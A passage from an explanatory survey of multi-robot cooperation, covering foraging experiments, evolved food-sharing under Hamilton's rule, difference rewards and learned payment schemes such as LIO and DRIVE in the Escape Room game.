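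Q(own action, other's action) + α × Q(predicted response, own action)

The second term estimates what the agent would earn in the other's position, and uses that estimate instead of the other's actual reward. In simulated two-player dilemmas, including a reduced version of Cleanup, pairs of these agents learned to cooperate faster than agents with shared rewards, and cooperated more. The method requires a full view of the game and of the other agent's actions, and both agents must have the same actions available. Two identical carts could meet this last condition, unlike a cart and a robot arm.

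## Foraging robots: reward for one's own finds or for the group's

Foraging, in which robots search an area for items and carry them home, is a standard test for groups of robots. Warehouse robots do something similar when they fetch goods for orders. As in the apple games, robots that each try to collect as much as possible can leave the group with less overall. The usual cause is crowding near home, where loaded robots trying to get in and empty ones trying to get out block each other. Foraging is also simple enough for small, cheap robots, so in some of these experiments real robots did the learning.

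### Real robots that learned to yield

Physical robots were learning to forage by the mid-1990s. In *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems*, Mataric (1996) gave four wheeled robots ready-made behaviours: avoiding, dispersing, searching, going home and resting. The robots had to collect small pucks, and they only had to learn which behaviour to use in which situation. There were only 16 situations, defined by four yes-or-no conditions: holding a puck, being at home, being near another robot, and night-time, when the robots were supposed to rest.

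Even this was hard to learn from a reward that came only when a robot dropped a puck at home, because noise or another robot could spoil an attempt at any point. Mataric compared that reward with one that rewarded several goals separately, and with another that also used progress estimators, which rewarded or penalised the robot as it made or lost progress towards its current goal. She recommended the progress estimators, partly because they made a robot less likely to earn a reward by luck for the wrong behaviour.

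Better individual rewards did not reduce the crowding. Zimmer (1995), in *The Sharebots*, reports that Mataric's robots learned to forage but kept interfering with one another. "It's always in your interest to go," Mataric told him, but the robots jam when they all go.

Mataric (1997) therefore had four robots learn two social rules, yielding to a nearby robot and announcing where they had found pucks. A robot with an individual reward has no reason to learn either, because announcing pucks brings it no reward and yielding means it gets its own reward later or not at all.

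In her solution, each robot used short-range radio to broadcast what it was doing and what reward it was getting. When one robot stopped to let another through, the second robot reached its goal, earned a reward and shared it with the one that had stopped. Similarly, a robot that announced pucks received a share once a neighbour had followed the message and found them. The effect was similar to a team reward that covered robots only while they were close enough to affect each other.

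Lybäck (1999), in *Transient Diversity in Multi-Agent Systems*, lists the three kinds of social reinforcement in Mataric's system:

- the robot's own judgement of its progress towards its current goal
- observation of what the other robots do
- reward that the other robots receive

The reward for a robot's own progress is still an individual one. After one robot has tried yielding, others can observe and imitate it. The shared reward makes yielding worthwhile for the robot that yields.

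All four robots learned both rules in over 90% of trials, taking 20 to 25 minutes on average. The group then collected a fixed number of pucks in less time, twice as fast according to Zimmer. Sometimes two robots stopped for each other, but small random differences in their sensors and motors broke the tie.

Because the robots learned to announce pucks at the same time as they learned to yield, the faster collection doesn't show how much yielding helped. Announcing pucks would save search time even for robots that never got in each other's way. The method also assumes that two robots in the same place at the same time will earn the same reward for the same action. This assumption is reasonable for identical robots with one job, but less so when a loaded robot meets an empty one, and it fails if a robot's owner can gain by having it broadcast false rewards.

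### Evolved robots that share food

Other researchers used artificial evolution to produce helpful robots without any learning. In this method, a string of numbers called a genome sets the strength of every connection in a robot's neural network, which stays fixed for the robot's whole life. After each round of trials, a program copies the genomes of high-scoring robots more often than those of low-scoring ones and adds random mutations to create the next generation. The population changes over generations, but unlike in reinforcement learning, no robot changes its own behaviour in response to its score.

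*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes a foraging task with ten robots the size of sugar cubes. The robots scored by pushing tokens to a white wall. A robot could push a small token alone, which earned that robot 1 point. A large token took at least two robots to push and earned every robot in the group 1 point.

A large token was therefore worth ten points to the group, compared with one for a small token. But a robot that helped push a large token got one point, the same as for a small token, although the work was harder. It also got that point when other robots did the pushing, so it could free-ride.

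When the arena contained only large tokens, the robots evolved to work together to push them in all 20 repetitions of the experiment. When it contained both large and small tokens, groups of unrelated robots always specialised in the small ones, while groups of clones, which all had the same genome, mostly pushed the large ones. Winfield (2024) reports in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* that the experiment used 1,000 robots in teams of ten, over 300 generations.

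Floreano and Keller report a similar result for robots that could use a light to signal where food was. Signalling attracted competitors, much as announcing pucks did for Mataric's robots. Related robots evolved to signal anyway, but unrelated ones never did when selection acted on individual scores.

These experiments compared two extremes. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, measured how much relatedness was enough. Altruism here means an act that lowers the score of the robot performing it and raises the scores of others. The biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964 that such behaviour spreads when

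rb − c > 0

where c is the cost to the altruist, b is the total benefit to the others and r is their relatedness to it.

The square arena had 50 cm sides and held eight robots and eight food items. A robot collected an item by pushing it into a 4 cm zone along the one white wall. Two of its network's three outputs set the wheel speeds, and the third determined whether the robot kept or shared the item. Keeping an item earned the robot c points, while sharing it earned the robot nothing and gave the other seven b points in total, or b/7 each. By choosing c and b, the researchers could set exactly how much a robot gave up by sharing and how much the others gained.

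They set relatedness by putting different numbers of clones into each group:

| Group of eight | Relatedness |
|---|---|
| Eight robots drawn at random | 0 |
| Three clones of one genome, three of another, two of a third | about 0.25 |
| Six clones and two different robots | about 0.54 |
| Seven clones and one different robot | about 0.75 |
| Eight clones | 1 |

These values are close to the chance that two members of a group have the same genome. In the group with seven clones, if c = 1 and b = 2, a clone that shares an item gives 6 × 2/7 = 1.71 points to robots with its own genome, because they are six of the seven that benefit. The eighth robot has a different genome from the rest, so none of the benefit goes to its own genome when it shares. The average over all eight robots is 1.5 points, which is r × b. This is more than the 1 point that a robot gives up by sharing, so a genome that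 shares will spread. In the groups with three, three and two clones, the average is only 0.5 points, so sharing will die out.

Waibel and colleagues combined the five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit. For each of the 25 combinations, they evolved 20 separate populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations in a physics simulation. In a single real arena, the trials for one of the 500 populations would have taken a million minutes, or nearly two years without a break. The team had earlier loaded evolved genomes onto real robots, which behaved much like the simulated ones.

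Altruism appeared where Hamilton's rule predicted it. In every case, robots shared little of their food when r was below c/b and much of it when r was above. When the two were equal, robots shared about half their food on average, which was not significantly different from their starting level. Separate populations also diverged much more in that case, as the rule implies, because sharing and keeping food are then equally advantageous.

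The match was as close as the experiment could detect. Relatedness rose in steps of about 0.25, so the results can only place the switch between two steps. The rule also held even though a single mutation often changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter, whereas many derivations of the rule assume that each mutation has only a small effect.

The researchers did ensure that one assumption held: the cost and benefit of sharing an item were the same however many other robots shared. This assumption fails for crowding, where the cost of giving way at a doorway depends on how many other robots also give way.

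### Relatedness as a weight on others' reward

Hamilton's rule requires r > c/b, or equivalently 1/r < b/c. This has the same form as the threshold for reward exchange, where a chore becomes worth doing once the keep-to-receive ratio falls below b/c. Relatedness, r, therefore acts like the weight a robot puts on another robot's reward divided by the weight it puts on its own.

In the aisle example, clearing the boxes takes a robot one minute and saves the other robot two, so Hamilton's rule favors clearing them when r is above 1/2. That matches the earlier threshold of w = 1/3, where the ratio w/(1 − w) is 1/2. Clones, with r = 1, correspond to a team reward. In SocialJax's Clean Up, the smallest sufficient ratio was 0.5, the relatedness of full siblings.

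The comparison helps in estimating how much concern for others is enough, but it is little help in predicting whether a robot will learn to act on that concern. Evolution scores a whole genome over many trials, whereas a learning robot also has to solve credit assignment. However, a designer who trains robots can write the weight on others' gains directly into the reward instead of breeding clones. The planning software of some exploring robots includes a similar weight.

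The comparison can also mislead, because robots trained with parameter sharing look like clones. The SocialJax agents shared a network and still behaved selfishly under individual rewards. In Waibel and colleagues' experiment, a cloned genome spreads according to the scores of all its copies, including the points they receive from each other. An update to a shared network, by contrast, uses only the reward of the agent that acted.

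### The difference reward

A robot that weighs everyone's reward equally has the right goal, but its reward also rises and falls with everyone else's luck. The difference reward keeps the goal and removes most of that noise. For robot i, it is

Dᵢ = G(all robots) − G(all robots except i)

where G is the group's result. Kaminka (2025), in *Swarms can be rational*, traces the idea to Wolpert and Tumer, who called it the wonderful life utility. Economists know the same quantity as a marginal contribution.

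Suppose four robots collect 10 items each, for a total of 40. A fifth robot joins them and collects 8, but crowding cuts the other four to 7 each. The group now collects 8 + 28 = 36. The fifth robot's individual reward is 8, but its difference reward is 36 − 40 = −4, because the other four lose 12 items in total while it collects only 8.

Now give the fifth robot a second option, a distant patch where it finds only 5 items but gets in nobody's way:

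| What the fifth robot does | Individual reward | Others' total | Group total | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Joins the crowded patch | 8 | 28 | 36 | −4 |
| Works the distant patch | 5 | 40 | 45 | 5 |

With an individual reward, the robot will learn to join the crowd, which is the worst of the three options for the group. The difference reward ranks the options in the same order as the group total.

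This is no accident of the numbers. Suppose robot i switches from action a to action a′ while the others carry on as before. The second term in the formula describes a group without robot i, so the switch can't affect it. It cancels out when one difference reward is subtracted from the other:

Dᵢ(a′) − Dᵢ(a) = G(a′, others) − G(a, others)

Any switch that raises the robot's reward therefore raises the group's result by the same amount. In the table, moving from the crowded patch to the distant one adds 9 to both. Game theorists call a game with this property a potential game. If robots in such a game improve their choices one at a time, they eventually reach a point where no robot can do better by changing alone. That point may still not be the best result, because reaching it might require two robots to change together.

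A team reward has the same property, since it is G itself. Subtracting the second term improves on this by removing what the other robots would have achieved anyway. If another robot finds three extra items for reasons unrelated to robot i, the team reward rises by 3 but robot i's difference reward stays the same.

Difference rewards don't divide up the group's total, so every robot's reward can be negative even when the group is collecting plenty. Suppose five identical robots share the crowded patch, with no distant patch available. Removing any one of them would raise the total from 36 to 40, so each has a difference reward of −4. If all five responded by leaving at once, the group would collect nothing. Now suppose only one leaves, and that three robots alone would collect 33. Each of the remaining four then has a difference reward of 40 − 33 = 7, so it has good reason to stay. The parked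 robot would get −4 again if it returned, so it has good reason to stay parked, and the identical robots settle into different roles under the same reward rule.

### Estimating the difference reward with a clock

A robot can't observe how the group would have done without it. A simulator can sometimes measure this by rerunning the same episode without the robot. A physical robot has to estimate it, and a robot in the middle of an arena can't even count how many items the group has brought home.

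Kaminka and Douchan (2025), in *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better*, replace the count of items with time. Their robots learn only what to do when they are about to collide with another robot, choosing from a short list of ready-made avoidance methods. They don't learn how to search or carry. Each robot's activity is divided into repeated cycles. A cycle starts with a collision, followed by avoidance time A, while the robot gets clear, and working time P, which lasts until the next collision.

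If a working robot collects items at a steady rate, the group's harvest depends only on the total time lost to avoidance. Suppose five robots run for an hour and each collects one item per five minutes of work. If they lose 100 minutes in total to avoidance, they work for 200 minutes and collect 40 items. Each five-minute cut in avoidance adds one item, no matter which robot saves the time.

An earlier reward, the effectiveness index, used only the robot's own share of lost time:

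EI = A / (A + P)

Lower values are better. Because the reward is individual, it creates a dilemma at the entrance to the home area. A robot entering should back off and let others out first, but backing off adds to its own avoidance time, so it learns to push in. The robots inside then lose time trying to get past.

Kaminka and Douchan take the sum of this index over all robots as the group's result and apply the difference formula to it. The part that concerns the robot's own time reduces to the old index. The rest is the extra avoidance time that its presence causes the others, divided by the length of the cycle. They call the result the aligned effectiveness index:

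AEI ≈ (A + extra avoidance time of the others) / (A + P)

The derivation has to define a robot's absence. The robot could be missing altogether, or present but stuck in avoidance for the whole cycle. If the cycle length is the same in both cases, the two definitions give values that differ by exactly 1 for every action, so the choice doesn't change which action is best.

The robot can measure A and P with its own clock, but not how much time the other robots lose. It estimates that loss by multiplying the number of nearby robots by a guess at how long each is delayed. Kaminka and Douchan tried several guesses, all taken from the robot's own experience. One was the robot's avoidance time in the current collision. Another, called "minimum over actions", was the lowest average avoidance time among the robot's avoidance methods.

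The choice of guess matters. Suppose three other robots are nearby. Pushing through takes a robot 2 seconds, but it collides again after 18 seconds of work, whereas backing off takes 5 seconds and is followed by 35 seconds of work.

| Method | Own index (EI) | AEI, guess = own time in this collision | AEI, guess = minimum over actions (2 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push through | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
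| Back off | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.275 |

With its own index, the robot prefers to push. Using its own time as the guess multiplies both values by four, so the preference doesn't change. The minimum guess adds 6 seconds to every collision, whatever the robot does. This lengthens a 20-second cycle proportionally more than a 40-second one, so the robot now prefers to back off.

None of these estimates measures the harm that a particular action does to neighbouring robots. A fixed penalty discourages frequent collisions, which is useful when a robot that pushes in immediately collides again. But if a robot could push through, block the doorway behind it and drive off into open space, the estimate would not include the harm to its neighbours.

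Kaminka's later version of the reward reaches a similar fixed charge by a shorter route. Let β be the value of a second of work and α the cost of a second of avoidance:

1. With the robot present, the group's result is the sum of βP − αA over all the robots.
2. Without it, Kaminka assumes that there would have been no collision, so every other robot would have worked for the whole cycle and earned β(P + A).
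3. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the robot's own βP − αA, minus (α + β)A for each of the others.
4. The robot can't measure the others' avoidance times, so it substitutes its own average from past collisions, and it counts only the robots it can sense.

If α and β are both 1 and the robot's average avoidance time is 3 seconds, the penalty with three neighbours is 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 per collision. Pushing through now scores 18 − 2 − 18 = −2 over 20 seconds, and backing off scores 35 − 5 − 18 = 12 over 40 seconds, so backing off is clearly better. With no neighbours, the penalty is zero and pushing through is slightly better, at 0.8 per second against 0.75.

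The theory treats every collision as involving the whole group, which is never true in a large group. Kaminka also says that there is no formal basis for using a robot's own average delay as an estimate of everyone else's, and no proof that robots learning separately from these estimates will reach the best result for the group.

### Mixed roles in a simulated warehouse

Kaminka and Douchan ran their simulated tests in Alphabet Soup, a warehouse simulator written by engineers at Kiva Systems, a warehouse robot company that Amazon bought. Letters represent items and words represent orders, and the robots carry buckets of letters to stations where the words are assembled. The score is the number of letters placed in the last 30 seconds of a ten-minute run.

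In the main experiment, 20 robots chose between two versions of an avoidance method, driving towards the emptiest direction for either 20 or 2,000 milliseconds. Before any learning, the researchers set the proportions of the two versions by hand. The group did worst when all the robots used the same version, whichever it was, and best when about 30 to 50% of the choices were the short one. This held both when some robots always used the short version and when every robot picked at random each time.

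The experiment measured the effect of a mix but not why it helps, though there is a likely explanation. If two robots meet and both move aside for an instant, they are still in each other's way, while if both move aside for a long time, one of them has wasted its effort. When one makes a long detour and the other a short one, the path clears and only one of them loses much time. As in the example with the parked robot, the best response to a crowd depends on what the others are already doing, so identical responses work poorly.

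Robots that learned from the plain effectiveness index found good mixes of methods on their own. Robots with a low learning rate, which tend to settle on one method each, did better than any fixed division of the group into two types, while robots with a high learning rate, which keep switching, did better than any fixed random mix.

This is a problem for the difference reward, since the plain index ignores a robot's effect on the others. When Kaminka and Douchan compared the two directly, which one did better depended on the learning algorithm. With ordinary Q-learning, which updates an estimate of each action's value after every cycle, the plain index beat every version that included a guess at other robots' delay. With a variant that gives more weight to longer cycles, the version with the minimum guess did best. The simulation is stronger evidence for mixed roles than for any particular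 estimate of the difference reward.

Kaminka's review of 15 years of this research is more positive. It reports that experiments that included some estimate of a robot's effect on others produced better results than earlier ones that didn't. It also reports that rewards measured in time worked as well as, or better than, difference rewards computed from the actual number of items. This is likely because time-based rewards provide feedback after every collision, whereas a robot may have many collisions between one item and the next.

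### Four and eight robots on a tabletop

The physical tests used Krembots, cylindrical robots 6.5 cm across, on a 150 by 80 cm table. A robot that reached one of eleven fixed stations counted as having picked up an item and then had to find its way to a lit corner. The Krembots could not work out where they were, so they searched at random. Each run lasted an hour, but Kaminka and Douchan counted only the last 15 minutes, to give the learning time to settle. The robots again chose between a short and a long version of one avoidance method, this time lasting 500 and 10,000 milliseconds.

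Groups of four robots did best when every robot always used the short version. Robots that learned from the plain index with ordinary Q-learning did worse. Those that learned with the variant that favours longer cycles came close to the best result and chose the short version about 95% of the time. With eight robots, mixed groups did best, and learning robots reached a roughly even mix.

The difference between four and eight robots fits the crowding explanation. On a table with few robots, a brief sidestep is usually enough, and a long detour only wastes time. Kaminka and Douchan conclude that variety can matter a great deal but isn't always necessary. They also mention earlier simulations in which foraging robots did better when they all behaved alike, and suggest this was because those robots could tell each other where to find items.

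Real robots can develop different roles even when they all receive the same reward. In another of Mataric's 1997 experiments, two six-legged robots had to push a box to a light, and the box was too large for either to deliver alone. They pooled their sensor readings, took turns choosing the actions for both, and received the same reward apart from noise. Each learned a strategy for its own end of the box, so one became a left-pusher and the other a right-pusher. They learned the task in over 85% of trials, in an average of 7.3 minutes.

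Mataric's robots and the Krembots learned on the hardware, in minutes or an hour, while gridworld agents need millions of steps. This was possible because their designers had left them very little to learn. A Krembot chose between two ready-made manoeuvres and treated every collision with another robot as the same situation. Kaminka warns that distinguishing situations, such as by the neighbours' positions, greatly increases the number of cases. Real robots also have trouble telling a collision with another robot from one with a wall, and only the first requires coordination.

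Rewarding working time instead of collected items works only if a robot that is free to work does collect items. When the search program was ineffective, Kaminka's robots sometimes learned to drive around without collecting anything, because the reward counted the time they spent working and not what they brought back.

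## The lever and the door: robots that pay each other to help

Mataric's foraging robots shared reward automatically whenever they were close together. Robots can also learn whom to reward, for what, and how much. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, tested this idea in a small game called Escape Room, which several later studies reused.

### The Escape Room game

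The game has three positions: a start, a lever and a door. M of the N robots must hold the lever for the door to open. A robot loses 1 point for pulling the lever or walking to a shut door, gains 10 for leaving through the open door, and loses nothing for staying put. All the robots move at once, and an episode ends when a robot gets out or after five steps. Yang and colleagues write the game as ER(N, M). The best possible total is 10 × (N − M) − M, which is 9 points for two robots and one lever-puller.

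The table shows the rewards for a single step of ER(2,1), with robot A's first.

| | B stays | B pulls the lever | B goes to the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A stays** | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 0, −1 |
| **A pulls the lever** | −1, 0 | −1, −1 | −1, 10 |
| **A goes to the door** | −1, 0 | 10, −1 | −1, −1 |

Robot A scores −1 in every column if it pulls the lever and 0 if it stays, so a selfish robot never pulls. The door then never opens, and the best either robot can do is stay at the start and score 0.

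Suppose the robot that leaves pays p points to the one at the lever. The lever-puller ends up with p − 1 points and the other robot with 10 − p, so any payment between 1 and 10 leaves both better off. A payment of 5.5 gives them 4.5 points each. A payment of 1.1 also benefits both, but it gives the lever-puller only 0.1 points and the other robot 8.9.

Unlike in the aisle example, where both robots should do the same thing, the robots here have to take different roles, because two robots at the lever earn −1 each. With a fixed reward exchange, they would also open the door if each passed on more than an eleventh of its reward, but someone would have to set that share in advance.

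### Why paying is hard to learn

The simplest approach is to make giving a reward one of the actions a robot can choose. Lupu and Precup introduced this in 2020 and called it gifting. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes two versions. In zero-sum gifting, the giver loses whatever the recipient gains, so the group's total stays the same. In the budget version, each agent gets a gift allowance each episode, and its gifts don't reduce its own reward until the allowance runs out. In a later method, from *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), each agent adjusts what fraction of its reward goes to each of the others.

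Zero-sum gifts seem best suited to games where cooperation is stable once it starts. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) used them mainly in such coordination games, to make agents more likely to settle on the outcome that is better for everyone.

The difficulty in Escape Room is timing. If A pays B 2 points each time B pulls the lever, B will start to pull more often, but only after many episodes of learning. An ordinary learning algorithm credits an action only with the rewards that follow it in the same episode. Within that episode, A loses 2 points and the payment does not yet change what B does. A may therefore learn to stop paying before B has learned to pull.

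### Learning to Incentivize Others

Yang and colleagues' method, called Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), lets the giver take the recipient's learning into account. Each robot has an ordinary policy and a separate network, the incentive function, that decides its payments. The incentive function takes in the robot's own observation and the other robots' actions. It outputs a payment to each of the others, between zero and a fixed maximum, which was 2 points in Escape Room. Training repeats four steps:

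1. The robots play an episode. At each step, a recipient's total reward is its reward from the environment plus all the payments it receives.
2. Each recipient updates its policy. It makes each action it took more likely in proportion to the total return that followed, so actions that earned payments become more likely.
3. The robots play a second episode with their updated policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function to increase

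own environment return in the second episode − α × payments made in the first episode

The last term is the cost of giving, and α sets its weight. To find out which way to adjust a payment, the giver multiplies two effects:

effect of the payment on its own return = (effect of the payment on the recipient's policy) × (effect of the recipient's policy on the giver's return)

The first effect, how far a payment shifts the recipient's policy, follows from the update rule in step 2. The giver estimates the second effect from the new episode. In Escape Room, A can work out that paying B for pulling makes B pull more often, and that A earns 10 points when B pulls. With several recipients, the giver adds up the results across them.

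Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents reach mutual cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the aisle. Suppose A pays B an amount c for clearing the boxes and d for leaving them. Clearing always costs B one minute more than leaving, so each update changes B's probability of clearing in proportion to

c − d − 1

A gains two minutes whenever B clears, so each of A's updates raises c and lowers d. Once c exceeds d by more than 1, B clears more and more often. B's payments have the same effect on A.

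The proof leaves out the cost of giving, whose weight, α, is hard to set in practice. The cost lowers payments from the first episode, before any recipient has had time to learn from them. If α is too large, payments fall to zero, and if it is zero, robots may pay for useless actions. Yang and colleagues used an α of 1 in Escape Room, with a slower learning rate for the cost, but only 0.0001 in the apple game Cleanup. A payment of 2 points in Cleanup therefore counted as a loss of 0.0002 points when the giver learned what to pay, while the recipient learned from the full 2 points.

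### What the payments achieved

Over 20 runs, LIO agents came close to the best possible totals, which are 9 points in ER(2,1) and 8 in ER(3,2). The agents that ended up at the lever had received payments for pulling it and almost nothing for other actions. Selfish learners without payments either stayed at the start or went to the shut door, and their total was negative. Agents with a gift action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs.

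In the main version of LIO, each agent has access to the others' policies and learning updates, which rival owners would be unlikely to allow. In a decentralised version, each agent estimates the others' policies from their behaviour. The agents also solved both games this way, though more slowly. They still need access to each other's observations and rewards.

Other methods leave the payments to a central designer. One of these, *IQ-Flow* (2023), reached the best total of 28 in ER(5,2), and faster than an earlier method.

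Yang and colleagues also trained pairs of LIO agents on two small Cleanup maps, with five runs each. One agent specialised in cleaning, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they earned nearly as much reward as a pair that a central program had trained on their joint reward. Agents with a gift action also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples.

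For much of the training, the harvester paid its partner more for cleaning shots that hit waste than for shots that missed. After 40,000 episodes, it also paid for misses, probably because its partner had stopped missing and the harvester no longer had examples of misses to learn from. Yang and colleagues suggest that continued exploration can prevent this, though it may cause some lapses in cooperation.

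### Simulated TurtleBots that break the rules

Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023) brought LIO closer to robotics in *PIMbot*. They set up Escape Room in Gazebo, a robot simulator, using TurtleBot3s, which are small wheeled research robots. They then tested what happens when one robot departs from the payment scheme, with 10 runs per setting.

In one test, a robot ignored the payments it received and learned only from the environment's reward, but kept paying the others. The group settled on the best solution sooner:

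| Game | Episodes when all accept payments | Episodes when one ignores them | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER(4,2) | 14,000 | 10,500 | 25% |
| ER(2,1) | 20,000 | 12,500 | 37.5% |

The robot that ignored payments consistently earned more than the others. Having one such robot may also explain the faster learning. When every robot accepts payments, each could end up at the lever or the door, and the group has to work out which robot goes where. A robot that the others cannot pay to pull the lever will aim for the door. With two robots, that leaves the lever to the other one, which would explain why the reduction was larger in ER(2,1).

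The group doesn't benefit in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the robot that ignored payments reached its highest reward, which it could do only by exploiting its partner. In Escape Room, the group needs one robot to take the large reward at the door, whereas in the aisle the group does best if neither robot exploits the other.

Other departures did more damage. False payments can end cooperation, and so can a robot that refuses to take part.

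The effect of a missing robot depended on whether the team had a spare. ER(2,1) and ER(4,3) need every robot, and the success rate in both games fell to zero when one did not participate. ER(4,2) needs only two robots at the lever and one at the door, so the other three could still finish the task. Under the game's rewards, however, three active robots can earn at most 8 points in total, compared with 18 for four.

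Nikkhoo and colleagues suggest that robots should keep exploring independently of the payment scheme, though they warn that this may not help if a task has no optimal solution. They also suggest that a central unit could manage the robots' policies and payments. This would suit a single owner better than rival owners, who would have to agree on who runs it. Finally, they suggest redesigning tasks to rely on fewer robots. They didn't test any of these safeguards, but the result for ER(4,2) supports the last one.

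Even with only three positions to choose from, physical robots would learn this game slowly. At 10 seconds per move, 20,000 episodes of up to five moves each would take up to 11.6 days without a break.

### When the payments stop

Once a robot habitually pulls the lever, the other robot can keep more reward by paying the lever-puller less. Yang and colleagues saw signs of this in a version of Escape Room where only one robot could use the door. The lever-puller's average reward stayed below zero even with payments included, so it would have done better staying at the start.

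Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this kind of exploitation by comparing two returns:

exploitation = return from learning selfishly − return from cooperating, including payments

A negative result counts as zero. In the original ER(2,1), selfish learners run to the closed door and lose a point each, so a lever-puller who also scores −1 doesn't look exploited. Chelărescu therefore lowered the reward at the door from 10 to 1.1. Selfish learners then stayed at the start and scored 0.

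With LIO, one agent learned to leave by the door while the other kept pulling the lever after its payments had stopped. The lever-puller therefore did worse than if it had never cooperated. It probably didn't correct this because an agent has to try an action to learn that it is better, and by then exploration had become rare, so it seldom tried staying put.

Chelărescu then gave the agents an action for rejecting payments. This reduced the exploitation but also ended the cooperation, and both agents went back to staying at the start.

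This was a hard test for rejection. The door gave only 1.1 points, so a payment had to be between 1 and 1.1 to leave both agents better off, whereas the original game allows anything from 1 to 10. The sender also lost any payment that the other agent rejected. The results show that a right to refuse can prevent cooperation, but they might differ in a game that had more to share and let senders keep rejected payments. Chelărescu suggests giving recipients some of LIO's foresight, so they can consider how accepting a payment would change their own later behaviour.

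The payer can also lose. When Chelărescu ran LIO in Cleanup, one agent earned about 100 points by cleaning and receiving payments, while the harvester that paid it ended up at −60. Selfish agents earned about 5 each, so LIO raised the pair's total from 10 to 40 but left the harvester worse off. A likely cause is the tiny cost weight in Cleanup, which gave the harvester very little reason to limit its payments.

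### When the size of the rewards changes

A payment that is large enough now can become too small if the rewards change. A company might switch a robot's reward from simulated points to measured energy savings, or raise the value of deliveries when demand is high. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) studies changes that multiply all the rewards by a positive number, add a constant, or do both. These changes preserve the dilemma because they keep the payoffs in the same order.

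They compared their method with several others, including one called MATE, in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x. Mutual cooperation earns each agent 2x extra. If only one cooperates, it gains x and the defector loses x. For cooperation to be at least as good as defection in a prisoner's dilemma, the token must satisfy

x ≥ the larger of P − S and (T − R)/3

In the aisle, P − S is 1 and (T − R)/3 is 1/3, so a token worth 1 is just enough. If the owner measures the delays in seconds instead of minutes, the threshold rises to 60, and a token worth 1 has almost no effect.

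Altmann and colleagues' method, DRIVE, calculates the payment from the difference between two agents' rewards:

1. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own average reward over the current round of training and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. With several neighbours, an agent uses the lowest difference.

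Suppose A keeps leaving the boxes and scores 0, while B keeps clearing them and scores −3. A sends 0, and B replies with −3 − 0 = −3. A's reward falls to −3 and B's rises to 0, so they have swapped rewards. When both clear or both leave the boxes, the difference is zero and neither reward changes.

| Method and unit | Other clears: clear / leave | Other leaves: clear / leave | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
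| Token of 1, minutes | 1 / −1 | −2 / −2 | Clear, or a tie |
| Token of 1, seconds | −58 / −1 | −179 / −120 | Leave |
| DRIVE, minutes | −1 / −3 | 0 / −2 | Clear |
| DRIVE, seconds | −60 / −180 | 0 / −120 | Clear |

The full swap assumes that the behaviour has gone on long enough for B's average to reach −3. If both robots usually clear, B's average is about −1. If A then leaves the boxes once, its reward falls only from 0 to −1, the same as for clearing. An occasional lapse therefore neither benefits A nor really penalises it, but a penalty builds up if A keeps leaving them.

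Altmann and colleagues tested the methods in a prisoner's dilemma, a coin-collecting game with two or four agents, and a version of Harvest with 12. Each method had 20 runs of 4,000 training rounds, with 10 episodes per round. They tried four kinds of change:

- a steady rise to five times the original rewards
- a decay to about 2% of them
- a jump to ten times the original, followed by smaller steps up
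- a repeated swing towards zero and back, with a shrinking peak

Without any changes to the rewards, DRIVE and MATE produced the most cooperation in the coin games and Harvest. DRIVE was slightly ahead in the four-agent coin game, and MATE in Harvest. The first three kinds of change did not significantly affect DRIVE. With the repeated swings, its cooperation dropped when the rewards were close to zero, then recovered. MATE maintained its cooperation only in Harvest with steadily rising rewards, and in some other cases it did worse than learning without any payments.

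LIO's performance held steady in the four-agent coin game but got much worse elsewhere. One reason is that its payments were capped, at 3 points in the prisoner's dilemma. When the rewards are ten times as large, an agent scores 10 points less by clearing than by leaving, so even the maximum payment can't make clearing worthwhile.

DRIVE relies on honest reports. A defector that never sends its reward avoids the penalty, and a neighbour that sends a false reward difference can cause an unfair penalty. In larger groups, one honest neighbour is enough to penalise a defector that follows the protocol.

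The theory also assumes that every agent's rewards change in the same way. That holds when a whole fleet switches to a new unit of measurement, but not when a sensor wears on one robot. If only A's rewards become ten times as large, subtracting them from B's no longer shows who is exploiting whom. Two owners who score their robots on different scales would have the same problem from the start.

### What a payment means between owners

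Within one company's fleet, a payment can be a number that one robot's program adds to another robot's reward. The company loses nothing by creating it and benefits from the extra cooperation. Between companies, the number is worthless unless something of value comes with it. If the owner of robot B let robot A add points to B's reward, B could learn to hold levers for A while B's owner paid for the electricity and lost the robot's working time. B's owner would need to receive a real payment and reward B only for the amount received.

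Energy is one possible currency. *RoboComm* (2025) proposes that delivery robots from different organisations recharge each other wirelessly, using signed transactions and smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically). A robot would also earn credits towards maintenance and upgrades. Mastercard has already launched a service that lets AI agents pay each other, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). Such a service can transfer money, but the owners still need a way to check that the robot held the lever.

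The payments may be small. In *SPARCAS*, competing robots use auctions to settle conflicts over their paths. In an experiment on a 100 × 100 map, about 95% of the robots never had to pay. With 75 robots, the average payment was about 0.5% of the average value a robot gained, and no robot paid more than it gained. The auction rules set these payments, so the robots, unlike those in LIO, did not have to learn what to offer.

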